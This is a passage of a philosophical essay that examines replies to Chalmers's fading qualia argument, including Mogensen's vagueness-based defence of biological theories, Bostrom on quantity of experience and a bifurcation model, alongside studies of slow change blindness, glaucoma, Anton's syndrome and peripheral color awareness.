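Chalmers also needs to deny that going through the right sequence of states is enough for experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, explains what follows if a functionalist accepts that it is enough. Suppose a machine goes through states 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 while a counter ticks from 1 to 6. If the counter's first and fourth readings stand for state 1, its second and fifth for state 2, and its third and sixth for state 3, then the counter runs through the same sequence as the machine. With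 a suitable mapping, almost any physical object runs through any such sequence, so this functionalist would have to accept that a rock could have the same headache as a person.

The standard way out is to require that the states depend on one another and on the inputs in the right way, including in circumstances that never arise. A recording fails this test. Suppose an engineer replaces parts of the toy machine with devices that repeat what those parts did during a two-step press:

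| When someone presses the button | Original machine | Only B replays | A, B and C all replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | rings at step 4 | rings at step 4 | rings at step 4 |
| Step 2 only | silent | rings at step 4 | rings at step 4 |
| Never | silent | silent | rings at step 4 |

All three machines behave alike on the occasion of the recording, but each replacement makes the bell depend less on the button.

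We could do the same to the person at the basketball game, one neuron at a time, while the original evening repeats exactly. If the complete playback produces no feeling, a functionalist seems committed to an intermediate case like Joe's, as with Bishop's example of a brain that gradually loses its unused connections.

Chalmers's reply to Bishop, that beliefs fade along with experience, separates the two series. Joe can answer a new question sensibly, but if someone asks the half-replayed person a question that wasn't in the recording, half the brain will keep replaying the recorded evening. This person is not a functional duplicate of the original and certainly has a malfunction, so the case is not a counterexample to organizational invariance or to the introspection premise.

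It's still strange that the person's belief that the uniforms are red supposedly disappears because of how the brain would have handled questions that nobody asked that night. When people fall asleep, what happens in their brains changes, but here every neuron fires as it did before. Chalmers says that it is hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness, so dispositions are no worse off than other physical properties.

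Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, make that answer harder to defend. They simulated a network of five neurons that all fired in response to green light, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the green response and attached a device that compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only if the two differ. When they showed green light again, the device injected no current into the neurons they monitored, and the network's activity had its usual causes. Under red light, the device forced the network to repeat the green pattern. Switching on the device had therefore made every other pattern impossible without changing anything that happened under green light. A functionalist who ties experience to those other possible patterns has to say that a device can change or end an experience while injecting no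 current.

Functionalists could fall back on the view that experience requires neurons to actually cause one another's activity. On this view, the forced replay of 2022 ends experience, because the amplifier causes all the activity, while the idle device of 2025 leaves experience intact. A counter that replaced a whole brain could still lack experience, since it has no separate parts acting on one another. This seems the better position, but it gives up part of Chalmers's definition of functional organization, which covers what each part would do in every state.

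Neither version covers a playback confined to one region. Suppose only the visual cortex replays its recording, while the areas that reason, remember and speak work normally. The person thinks clearly and sincerely judges that the uniforms are bright red. If visual experience needs a visual cortex whose neurons respond to one another, this person is wrong in much the same way Joe was. The functionalist would do better to say that the experience survives as long as the rest of the brain receives the right signals. Blind people report seeing light and even color when electrodes stimulate their visual cortex, which is some evidence for this view.

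Those implants control few neurons. Gidon and colleagues note that if experience depends on neurons affecting one another, an implant that controlled enough of the cortex would make vision dimmer as engineers added electrodes. The patient would report that the picture was getting better, because their thinking would still receive every signal.

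## Views on which no one in the series is mistaken

An implant patient who reports a better picture while their vision dims would be making the same kind of mistake as Joe. Most replies to Chalmers accept that such a person could exist and try to make the error believable. Some philosophers instead hold that Robot, or some other functional duplicate, might feel nothing without anyone in the series having to misjudge their own experience. But Chalmers allows only two ways for experience to end, fading and sudden loss, so these philosophers must either find a third or defend one that he rejects.

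### Less and less of a brain

Mogensen starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue, much as water is H2O. Another liquid could be clear and drinkable without being water, and on this theory the same pattern in silicon would not be an experience. He takes the pattern to be one that ties together activity across much of the brain. (He borrows this idea from Stanislas Dehaene, who sees no reason why a simulated brain could not be conscious.) The argument then goes as follows:

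1. The original person's vivid experience of the game is one particular brain-wide pattern of neural activity, and a definitely different experience would be a different pattern.
2. Replacing neurons with chips doesn't change the pattern. It changes only what the pattern occurs in.
3. So no system in the series has a different experience, such as a fainter one. Each has the original experience or none.
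4. There is no exact number of neurons at which activity stops being brain activity. In the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether the pattern still qualifies.
5. In the middle, then, it is indeterminate whether the vivid experience occurs, and determinate that no other experience does.

"Indeterminate" means that neither answer is definitely right, as when someone asks whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Mogensen gives the example of a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping its shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of Plato there.

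On this account Joe never sees tepid pink. Either he is conscious and sees the red as vividly as he says he does, or he is not conscious and has no experience to be wrong about. Since Chalmers's introspection premise concerns conscious beings, Joe is not a counterexample to it.

Joe may still insist that he is definitely conscious, which is false. Mogensen sees no new difficulty in this, because everyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot says the same thing. The premise is also supposed to generalize from observed cases, and there is no agreed case of indeterminate consciousness among them. This seems right, since Joe's mistake would be about whether he is a borderline case, and he could not learn that from how a red uniform looks to him.

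### How a claim can be neither true nor false

Mogensen first relies on theories of vagueness that allow truth-value gaps, meaning that some statements are neither true nor false. On one such theory, supervaluationism, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On some versions, a statement is also closer to the truth if it is true on more of them.

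Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it would be reasonable to set the minimum share of neurons in a brain anywhere from 30 to 70 percent:

| Neurons remaining | Share of reasonable cutoffs on which it is a brain | "It has the vivid experience" | "It has a fainter experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | all | true | false |
| 60% | three quarters | neither | false |
| 50% | half | neither | false |
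| 40% | a quarter | neither | false |
| 20% | none | false | false |

The degree to which "it has the vivid experience" is true declines gradually here, but the brightness of anyone's colors does not. It is also never true to say of two neighboring systems that the first has the experience and the next doesn't, because that statement is true only if the cutoff falls exactly between them.

However, every cutoff makes some system the last one with the experience. "There is a last system with the experience" is therefore true, although no particular system can truly be called the last. Mogensen acknowledges this. Someone who objected to sudden loss may feel that this is still sudden loss, described differently.

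Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, replacing one particular neuron takes the person from full, vivid experience to nothing. Mogensen therefore also defends sudden loss.

### A sentence that fades on the page

He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until no sentence appears on the paper. The writing gets fainter, but every legible sentence, including the last, still describes bright yellow socks.

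An experience can represent a yellow jersey without being yellow itself. Mogensen suggests that in the replacement series, what does the representing decays while what it represents stays the same. Vivid experience could then end at a single step. The end point would not be arbitrary if consciousness requires a brain and replacing the neuron at that step turns the brain into something else.

Joe might not notice the decay. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If they know their experience mainly through what it represents, they can't easily detect a change that doesn't affect what it represents. Joe would be right about everything his experience represents, and it would not be baffling if he missed the rest.

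This works better for the uniforms than for the headache. How badly a headache hurts seems to belong to the feeling, and it is less obvious that the sufferer learns about it by attending to something the pain represents. One could answer that the pain represents a disturbance of a certain severity, which also stays the same. But not every biological theorist will want to tie feeling so closely to representation. Ned Block denies that every difference in the character of experience is a difference in what it represents, as Pautz and Stoljar explain in their *Introduction* to *Blockheads!*, a collection of essays on his work.

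### Replacing vision first

The argument so far leaves open which neurons the surgeon replaces first. Suppose the surgeon starts with all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. A biological theorist would naturally think that the patient's visual experience has gone, but that hearing and pain survive because their neurons are intact. The patient would then hear the crowd and see nothing, yet sincerely judge that the uniforms are bright red, which would be an even worse error than Joe's.

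To avoid it, Mogensen adds the holistic claim that no part of the brain-wide pattern is conscious by itself. Activity in the auditory neurons is an experience of shouting only because it belongs to a larger pattern that is conscious as a whole. What the patient experiences therefore depends on whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity. If it does, the patient has the entire experience, including the red uniforms. If it doesn't, the patient has no experience at all. If it is indeterminate whether the whole pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether the patient has any part of the experience.

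The case for holism comes from the unity of consciousness. When someone tastes a cake while remembering a childhood village, there is something it is like to have both experiences together. *Counting Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) describes a "top-down" explanation, suggested by Bayne and Chalmers, on which the experiences are unified because they are parts of one more complex experience. Mogensen's version says that a part is conscious only because it belongs to some such whole. On this view, a pain can continue while the rest of experience changes, but it can't exist outside every whole. Similarly, a sound wave can pass from air into water but can't exist without a medium.

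One might object that people who lose their visual cortex through injury keep their other experiences. Mogensen answers that their brain-wide pattern lacks visual information, so their total experience is different. In the patient with chips, visual information still contributes to the whole.

That answer implies that a visual cortex made entirely of silicon can contribute vivid red to someone's experience, provided that enough neurons survive elsewhere. If the surgeon then replaces the neurons for hearing and touch, the patient's visual experience at some stage becomes indeterminate and later ends, although nothing in the visual system has changed since the first operation. Anyone who favors biological theories because they suspect that the chemistry of visual neurons produces the look of red will find this very odd.

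In a working paper of March 2024, Mogensen called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his response. In the published version, he grants that people can reject holism without simply assuming that biological theories are false. But Chalmers accepts holism himself, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to Mogensen's reliance on it. Others might reject holism because they accept local theories of vision, but those theories also weaken the introspection premise. An opponent therefore needs some other reason to reject holism. Mogensen mentions one possibility, an argument by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee that doesn't depend on local theories, but Mogensen thinks his form of holism is weak enough to avoid it.

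### Whether experience can have borderline cases

Mogensen's account of Joe also requires that it can be indeterminate whether a system is having any experience, which is different from the system having a vague experience. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, points out that people can picture a speckled hen without picturing an exact number of speckles, and that doing so definitely feels like something. In a borderline case, it would be neither definitely true nor definitely false that being in that state feels like anything.

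Many philosophers, including Searle and Chalmers, think there can be no borderline cases of consciousness, usually because nobody can imagine one. If I try to imagine being barely conscious, I imagine something dim and confused, which is already an experience. Schwitzgebel replied in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) that the demand to imagine one is paradoxical. To imagine what a borderline case is like, someone would have to imagine a definite experience, which would not be a borderline case. So we should expect to be unable to imagine borderline cases whether or not they exist.

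His positive argument is that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He thinks a sharp line is hard to fit with most scientific theories, because they base consciousness on things that come in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information among its parts. The line would have to fall somewhere, perhaps between two nearly identical species of toad, and nothing in these theories suggests where.

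The evolution of experience raises the same difficulty. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a once popular view that experience is what it feels like to be a system that perceives, remembers and so on. If those abilities evolved gradually, it is natural to think that experience did too.

Jonathan Simon argued in 2017 that consciousness has no borderline cases. With an ordinary vague word such as "bald", one can show a competent speaker why a case is borderline by describing the man's hair. Simon argued that nobody could do this for consciousness, because whatever physical description one gives, one can still conceive of a being that fits it and has no experience at all. This should persuade people who think that the conceivability of zombies reveals something about consciousness itself. A biological theorist who thinks that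 zombies are conceivable but impossible can answer that a case may be borderline even if no description shows that it is. Mogensen cites Geoffrey Hall's 2023 paper *Is Consciousness Vague?* for the difficulties that such arguments face.

According to Schwitzgebel's *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague, though not in detail. In a 2021 book, Tye argued instead that consciousness in its most basic form has no borderline cases. This makes it hard to explain how consciousness could have arisen through gradual evolution, and in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023), Tye accepts that consciousness is found throughout nature. That is a lot to accept for the sake of a sharp boundary, and it may not provide one. As Schwitzgebel points out, most panpsychists still have to say which collections of particles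 are conscious subjects, and that line could be vague too. In the replacement series, the particles in the chips would also be conscious, but this wouldn't tell us whether Robot is.

Mogensen thinks it comes close to begging the question to insist that consciousness has no borderline cases. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks that consciousness is brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases. But someone who is sure that experience has no borderline cases can conclude from the same vagueness that experience isn't brain activity. The biological theorist has the stronger position, because Schwitzgebel's explanation of why borderline cases seem inconceivable removes the main reason for being sure that there are none.

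### The same experience, but less of it

Even someone who wants a definite answer about Joe can hold that his experience decreases in quantity without becoming fainter. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006) begins by arguing that two brains in exactly the same painful state contain two pains, not one. Otherwise, putting someone in agony would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere, and in an infinite universe one almost certainly does. So the amount of pain in the world can double without anyone's pain feeling different.

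He then argues that the amount needn't be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from unreliable parts. For example, an AND gate should output 1 only if both inputs are 1, but an unreliable one might give the right output only 99 percent of the time. A thousand such steps would all go right about once in 23,000 tries. A whole program could run correctly by luck, but this would be extremely unlikely.

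The lucky run would produce the experience if the parts were perfectly reliable, but not if their outputs were random and unrelated to their inputs, because the machine would then be mimicking the program only by coincidence. There is no plausible place for a cutoff between these extremes. Since all the parts are equally unreliable, there is also no reason for the colors to disappear before the sounds. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly with reliability while its quality stays the same, so a machine might have, say, 0.85 of an experience.

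If replacing neurons works in this way, Joe has less experience than the original person in the same sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are. His experience of red is fully red and his headache throbs, so he is right about both.

But Bostrom's machine doesn't show that this happens to Joe. The machine's experience shrinks because its parts follow the program less reliably, while Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. A critic would need a separate reason to think silicon reduces the quantity of experience. Bostrom's assumption that computers can be conscious suggests silicon doesn't. He claims only to have undermined one argument for organizational invariance, and allows that the principle may be plausible on other grounds.

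Mogensen objects that the proposal doesn't adequately explain the end of the series. If every decrease preserves the quality of experience and some experience always remains, Robot is conscious. If the quality stays the same until the last step, which removes all remaining experience, then experience disappears suddenly, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's case against that. Bostrom could fairly reply that if each replacement removed an equal share, the last one would remove about a hundred-billionth of an experience, which is hardly an abrupt change in quantity.

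It is harder to understand what the fraction means for Joe. Suppose a doctor could halve the quantity of his headache without changing how it feels. Joe would ask for a painkiller as urgently as before, and he would be right that it hurt just as much. Yet on Bostrom's view there would be half as much pain, and presumably half as much reason to treat it. Bostrom offers the comparison with one sufferer and two, but that comparison involves a second person whose pain has gone, and there is no such person in Joe's case. Bostrom also considers calling it indeterminate whether the lucky machine runs its program, with the fraction as a way of making a blunt concept more precise. That would bring his view closer to Mogensen's, though the two would still measure different things, since a second sufferer adds to the quantity of pain without making "someone is in pain" any truer.

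### A cliff in an equation

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, challenge the case against sudden loss. They argue that a phenomenon can change abruptly even if nothing underlying it does, contrary to what philosophers often assume. Their reason is that a system may spend most of its time near a stable state, and a small, smooth change can make that state disappear, so that the system has to move to a different one.

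Their example treats the vividness of experience, H, as something that changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that evidently doesn't start at zero, since the interesting values are negative. Vividness doesn't change when the right side equals zero, which happens at H = 0 and wherever L + H² − H⁴ = 0. The higher solution of that equation is H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. At L = 0, this gives H = 1. At L = −0.25, the square root is zero and H is about 0.71. For lower L, the number under the root is negative, so only H = 0 is left.

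| L | Where vividness settles if it starts high | Can it also rest stably at zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no |
| −0.1 | 0.94 | yes |
| −0.2 | 0.85 | yes |
| −0.25 | 0.71, but the slightest dip tips it toward zero | yes |
| −0.26 | 0 | yes |

Removing a few more neurons at this threshold therefore takes a person from fairly vivid experience to none. Mathematicians call such a change in the available stable states a bifurcation.

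Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows this equation, and only warn against assuming that it doesn't. Vividness also still passes through every value on its way down. Whether it does so quickly or slowly depends on the units of time, which the equation doesn't specify. Just past the edge, at L = −0.26, vividness first falls by only about 0.007 per unit of time. By the time it reaches 0.4, it is falling by about 0.05 per unit.

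The abrupt change is in whether a given level of vividness is stable. Mogensen argues that stability isn't a magnitude, so the example doesn't conflict with Chalmers's observation that magnitudes depend continuously on one another. If H measures vividness, consciousness itself can't depend on stability and vanish the moment the stable state disappears, because any value of H above zero means that there is some experience. For consciousness to depend on stability in this way, some other variable would have to take the place of vividness, and it isn't clear what it could be.

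The model also fails to avoid errors like Joe's. Between L = 0 and the edge, vividness declines from 1 to 0.71, yet everyone in the series still describes the same bright colors. During the drop that follows, vividness passes through 0.4 and 0.1 while the person insists that nothing has changed. These errors are smaller or briefer than Joe's, but of the same kind. A defender could choose an equation with a flatter approach to the edge and a faster drop, but would then need a reason to think that experience follows it.

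Another problem arises if, after experience has gone, the surgeon restores neurons until L is back at −0.1. Vividness stays at zero, because zero is stable there. A second patient who reached L = −0.1 from the other direction would have a vividness of 0.94. The two patients have the same number of neurons and behave alike, but only the second has any experience. The equation requires only that their histories differ, and doesn't specify what physical difference between them would account for this.

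### Duplicates with different pasts

Tye has argued, for unrelated reasons, that history does matter to experience. Phillips (2020) sets out the argument in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*. Tye holds that Block's crowd of people imitating a brain feels nothing, but that the traveler whose body comes to consist of tiny ships and a patient whose neurons are replaced one by one with chips both stay conscious. If all three have the functional organization of an ordinary person, organization can't explain why the crowd is different. Tye infers that the explanation lies in the past, because the traveler and the patient began as ordinary conscious people and the crowd didn't.

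On this view, nobody in the replacement series is mistaken, because nobody's experience fades. Robot feels everything that the original person felt. But a duplicate with a different past might feel nothing, so organizational invariance would still be false. Tye is in effect using Pelczar's distinction between one person at two times and two different people.

The view has a strange consequence if tiny people replace the neurons one at a time, as in Chalmers's version of Block's crowd. By Tye's reasoning, the resulting crowd should be conscious because it has the right sort of past, while an identical crowd assembled this morning should not be. Someone could then know everything about the present state of both crowds and still not know which of them was in pain.

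Tye supports his verdict on the crowd by comparing the crowd to a large corporation, and by saying that it would hardly be a tragedy if its artificial body fell into a coma. Phillips finds this far too confident. He also finds it unclear how closely the crowd is supposed to match a person. If it matches only in the ways that common sense describes, the traveler and the patient share much more of our psychology than the crowd does, and that difference could explain the verdicts without appeal to history. If each member of the crowd stands in for a neuron, that difference disappears, but the crowd is then much less like a corporation.

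Block agrees with Tye that the crowd feels nothing, but thinks this is because it lacks the biological mechanisms behind experience. On his theory, the patient with chips is in danger of losing experience regardless of the patient's past, and could then be wrong about it in the way Joe is.

Block's explanation has the advantage of not making two presently identical crowds differ in what they feel. But Phillips asks why biology should be the right level of explanation. Conscious people have brains, but they also process information and consist of elementary particles. Block also doesn't apply the biological theory consistently. Pautz and Stoljar note that if the theory is probably true, a silicon android that behaves like a person probably feels nothing. Yet Block has written that we have no idea what could give us reason to believe either that such an android is conscious or that it isn't.

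## What experiments and clinical cases show about unnoticed change

Philosophers try hard to rule out a case like Joe's because his errors seem so unlike any that sensible people make. Chalmers relies on familiar cases to support his claim that attentive, rational people judge their own experience well. Psychologists and eye doctors have studied less familiar cases, in which people miss changes that seem impossible to miss.

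Someone who fails to notice that a picture has changed is wrong about the picture but may still be right about their own experience. Such a case tests Chalmers's claim only if the experience changed too. It also matters whether the person's functioning changed. Joe receives the same signals as the original person and does the same things with them, which is not true of someone whose eyes are failing.

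### Changes too slow to catch the eye

In the early experiments on change blindness, people missed large changes in a scene when something such as an eye movement or a flash of blank screen hid the moment of change. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed that people could also miss a change because it was gradual. They made photographs in which one thing slowly appeared, disappeared or changed color over 12 seconds. In one, the chimney of a house faded away. Participants knew that something would change, searched for it, and clicked on the place at the end. The same changes were easy to see when they were sudden. Nine other people, who saw one version of each picture instantly replace the other, found 97 percent of the appearances and disappearances and 92 percent of the color changes.

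David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) applied the method to faces in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*. Each of their eight scenes showed three actors, one of whose expressions changed over 12 seconds from neutral to emotional or the reverse. People usually pay close attention to faces, so one might have expected these changes to be easy to notice.

Later studies made the changing area much larger. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, showed a 20-second video in which a big central area, such as the floor of a room, changed color over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. In Frey and Whitney (2026), *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, a cartoon couch in the middle of the screen slowly changed hue for up to 40 seconds.

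| Study | What changed | Viewers | Did they know to look for a change? | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simons and colleagues | an object appeared or disappeared | 11 | yes | 36% of changes |
| Simons and colleagues | an object's color | 12 | yes | 69% of changes |
| David and colleagues | a facial expression | 20 | yes | about 85% on a single viewing |
| Frey and colleagues | the color of a large central area | 417 | only that some things might change | 97% of people |
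| Frey and Whitney | the hue of a couch | 198 | no | 78% of people |

Some of the successes in the photograph study were probably luck, since people who saw only one version of each picture correctly guessed what would change 16 to 20 percent of the time. Participants found fewer color changes when the change was gradual (31 percent) than when a blank screen separated the two versions (41 percent). Simons and colleagues suggest that people don't bother to memorize the picture because they expect any visible change to draw their attention. One volunteer in a pilot study realized that memorizing would help, so they studied the picture at the start and kept both eyes shut until the end.

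The photographs are only weak evidence against Chalmers's claim. The changing objects were small, covering about 2 percent of the picture on average in the color experiment, and anyone who looked at the right spot could see the change. Someone inspecting the front door while the chimney fades is not attending to the chimney, even if they aren't distracted in the ordinary sense. The couch and the floor are harder to explain this way because they were large and in the middle of the view.

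### What the viewers remembered and saw

A viewer has to remember that the floor was yellow to notice that it has turned orange. Frey and colleagues tested this memory by covering the picture when the video ended, then showing a comparison picture and asking whether its floor was the same color as just before the cover appeared. Some people saw a plain gray cover, which leaves the brief visual memory of a scene mostly intact, while others saw a detailed cartoon, which overwrites that memory.

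After the gray cover, people accepted the final color more often than the starting color. After the cartoon, they accepted the two colors about equally often, though they tended to reject a very different color, such as purple for a floor that had gone from yellow to orange. In another experiment, with 308 people, the area stayed one color. After the cartoon, people accepted a similar color that had never been on the screen about as often as the real one.

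Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers had one memory that was precise but very brief and another that lasted but was too coarse to tell yellow from orange. Comparing the two memories would not have revealed the change. Even asking people about the color of the floor didn't help. When the researchers then asked what had changed, seven of 417 people mentioned the floor, and seven more gave answers too ambiguous to classify.

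On this account, a viewer could see orange at the end and correctly judge that it was orange, without realizing it had been yellow. This supports the idea, raised in reply to the dancing qualia argument, that people might miss a change because of how their memory works. It doesn't help explain Joe's case, because he is wrong about the color he sees now. The account also predicts that people would notice a slow change between very different colors, because even a coarse memory is enough to tell them apart.

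In the couch experiment, the viewers' experience may not have changed at all. Frey and Whitney stopped the change at a different moment for each person and asked them to pick the couch's hue from a color wheel while the couch was still on the screen. People tended to pick a hue that the couch had shown earlier. Among those who noticed no change, the chosen hue shifted by less than a fifth of a degree for every degree the couch's hue had shifted, which was not reliably different from no shift.

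Frey and Whitney explain this by serial dependence, the visual system's tendency to blend what it saw recently into what it sees now. If they are right, the couch looked much the same to these people throughout, so they were wrong about the couch but roughly right about their experience, and they are not examples of the error that Chalmers thinks is rare. In another version, a boat of the same hue replaced the couch at the moment of the question, and the bias mostly disappeared, which is evidence against a simple habit of choosing old colors. Other studies have found that attention strengthens serial dependence, so people may miss the change partly because they are watching the couch closely.

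But picking a hue is a kind of report. If someone's experience had kept up with the couch while their judgment lagged behind, they would have picked the same hue. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a lag in experience from a lag in judgment, which is the distinction at issue with Joe. The signals also changed in all of these studies. The light reaching the viewers' eyes changed, so their brains went through different states from those of someone watching a still picture.

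### Missing vision that doesn't look black

In glaucoma, damage to the optic nerve gradually destroys parts of the visual field, the area that a person can see without moving their eyes. Crabb, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, suspected that patients don't see the black tunnel often used to illustrate this loss. They tested the visual fields of 50 patients aged 52 to 82, all with good central vision and losses in both eyes, and asked them about their sight. Patients often described parts of the view as blurred or missing, seldom as black, and some were unaware that they had lost anything.

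Gagrani, Ndulue and colleagues recruited 12 patients whose visual field loss had been stable for two years for *What do patients with glaucoma see*. The patients used a tablet app to show how things looked to them in the damaged areas. The researchers built the app because earlier patients had described their sight as blurred or not impaired at all. Not noticing the loss can be dangerous, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology warns that many people with fairly advanced glaucoma think they are doing well because they don't have tunnel vision.

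These patients have surely lost some experience, since a patient who gets no signals from part of the view presumably doesn't see what is there. But having no experience of a region is different from experiencing it as black or empty. Nobody sees blackness behind their own head, and a patient may have just as little to notice in a damaged part of the visual field. A patient who says "my eyes are fine" isn't necessarily judging that the damaged region looks vivid, whereas Joe stares at the uniforms and judges that they look vivid.

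Glaucoma also changes function. During a visual field test, the patient fails to respond to lights in the damaged areas, which is how doctors find the loss. Joe would respond to every light. So glaucoma shows that rational people can lose part of their visual experience without realizing it, which casts doubt on the common assumption that anyone would notice. It doesn't show that experience can disappear while the ability to detect lights remains.

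### Blind people who say they can see

The blindness denial that Chalmers attributes to damaged thinking is called Anton's syndrome, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain. A patient might confidently describe a doctor's tie and get it wrong, or walk into a chair and blame the lighting. These patients resemble Joe much more closely than glaucoma patients do, because they make a sweeping claim about what they are seeing now, and telling them the truth doesn't change their minds.

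Chalmers writes that once the mechanisms that form beliefs are impaired, "anything goes", and such a person might equally believe that they are Napoleon. This would be a complete answer if all patients with Anton's syndrome were generally confused. Some are confused or forgetful, but clinicians have also described patients who are largely lucid on other subjects. "Anything goes" is too strong for a patient who can discuss the news sensibly and is wrong only about their sight, because the damage seems to have affected only one kind of belief.

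Chalmers could say with good reason that even this patient is irrational about their blindness. The patient keeps bumping into furniture and can't read the headline, and everyone tells them they are blind. A reasonable person would accept this evidence. Chalmers therefore doesn't need to call the patient irrational merely for being wrong about experience, which would invite Block's objection about what counts as a malfunction. Joe has no such evidence, since he reads the scoreboard correctly and never bumps into anything.

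It isn't certain that the patients are wrong about having visual experience. Chalmers says only that they likely have none. A patient might have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, and would then be right to report visual experience but wrong about its source. Researchers have little evidence on this besides the patient's word, but they can establish that function has changed enormously, since the patient can no longer do the things that sight makes possible.

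A lucid patient can therefore be massively wrong about their own sight without being generally irrational, which counts against a simple version of Chalmers's claim. The case gives less support to the idea that Joe is possible, because the patient's error comes with brain damage and a drastic loss of ability.

### A gray world with a colored center

Chalmers can less easily dismiss evidence from healthy people with normal vision. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) gave 160 such people virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The participants explored lifelike scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, for 20 seconds at a time, with no task except to look around naturally.

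The last scene began in full color. After seven seconds, the color began to fade everywhere except in a circle around the point where the person was looking. The fading took five seconds, and the surroundings were completely gray for the remaining eight. The circle moved with the person's eyes, so there was color wherever they looked.

The size of the circle varied, with 40 people for each size. The smallest had a radius of 10 degrees, about the size of a disk 20 centimeters across held at arm's length, and covered less than 5 percent of the display. Close to a third of the people who saw it noticed nothing. That share rose to half at a radius of 17.5 degrees, 65 percent at 25 degrees and 83 percent at 32.5 degrees. The researchers counted people as unaware only if they answered no to a series of increasingly direct questions, the last of which was about color, and then, after seeing the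 effect again, confirmed that they had not noticed it earlier.

When the experimenters pointed out the gray surroundings, every participant could see them clearly and was astonished to have missed them. The eye can therefore detect the loss of color, and the limit seems to lie in attention. This fits the exception Chalmers makes for distraction.

Attention didn't remove the limit entirely. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the color to disappear and pressed a button when it did. They caught only about half of the changes when the gray began 37.5 degrees from where they were looking. Cohen and colleagues note that a circle of that size fills less than a third of the view in everyday life. But the headset's display reached only about 45 degrees from the center, so the color loss these people missed was in a fairly thin ring at the edge.

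It is hard to say what participants in the main experiment experienced during the gray seconds. Their experience of the surroundings may have lost its color without their noticing, or they may have noticed and then forgotten. That part of their experience may have had little color to begin with, or their brains may have supplied color that was no longer in the picture. Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone would immediately forget such a striking loss, and think people were unaware of it. They acknowledge that it may be logically impossible to settle this by questioning people afterward.

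A small follow-up tested whether memory of a place affects awareness of color. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) had 12 people study several scenes and later showed them one with its outer parts in gray. Six first saw a neighboring view of the same place and reported the missing color on 33 percent of trials. The other six first saw a plain gray image and never reported it. Expecting particular colors may make their absence easier to notice, but groups of six are too small to show this convincingly.

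### Whether ordinary experience is rich or sparse

The uncertainty about those gray seconds is part of a long dispute about how much people experience at once. On the rich view, a person watching a game experiences detail and color across a wide field, along with the crowd noise and the pressure of the seat. On the sparse view, people experience only what they attend to, so someone absorbed in the game doesn't experience the seat until they think about it. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* notes that the dispute is mainly about what people experience in the periphery, the roughly 99 percent of the visual field outside the very center of gaze.

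Schwitzgebel used this dispute against Chalmers in 2010. He argued that the two sides mean the same thing by "experience" and that their experiences are not radically different, so at least one side must be badly wrong about its own experience. He saw nothing absurd in supposing that Joe could be badly wrong too, if thoughtful people with plenty of time to check can be so wrong about how detailed their own experience is.

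He also suggested how the error could arise. A child who opens the refrigerator to see whether the light is on will always find it on. Similarly, someone who wonders whether they can feel their shoes will immediately feel them, and may conclude that they had been feeling them all along.

The headset experiment suggests that healthy observers are wrong about their visual experience whether it is rich or sparse. If it is rich, many participants lost most of its color without noticing. If it is sparse, they had little color to lose, but people are wrong to think they ordinarily experience color across the whole view. They avoid both errors only if the brain kept the surroundings colored in experience after the picture turned gray.

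This last possibility is plausible. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes an illusion in which people stare at the center of a pattern whose outer part differs from it, for example in color or shape. After a while, the outer part often seems to match the center. In one experiment, the researchers then changed the center to match the outer part. Many people still saw the outer part as it would look if it matched the original center, which suggests that the illusion is more than a failure to attend to the outer part.

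Dennett offered a simpler explanation, that people mistake being able to look at something for already seeing it in detail. If so, they should be overconfident about what they see at the edges of their vision. Beatson and colleagues tested this by having people judge the tilt of a small pattern in the center of their view and of another far out to the side, with the two tasks made equally hard. People were less confident about the outer pattern. In another experiment, people had to recognize a type of scene, such as a beach or a forest, and were more confident when they saw only the outer part of the view. Because confidence depended on the task, Beatson and colleagues conclude that overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. They think the brain constructs some of the richness of peripheral vision from central vision and knowledge of the world.

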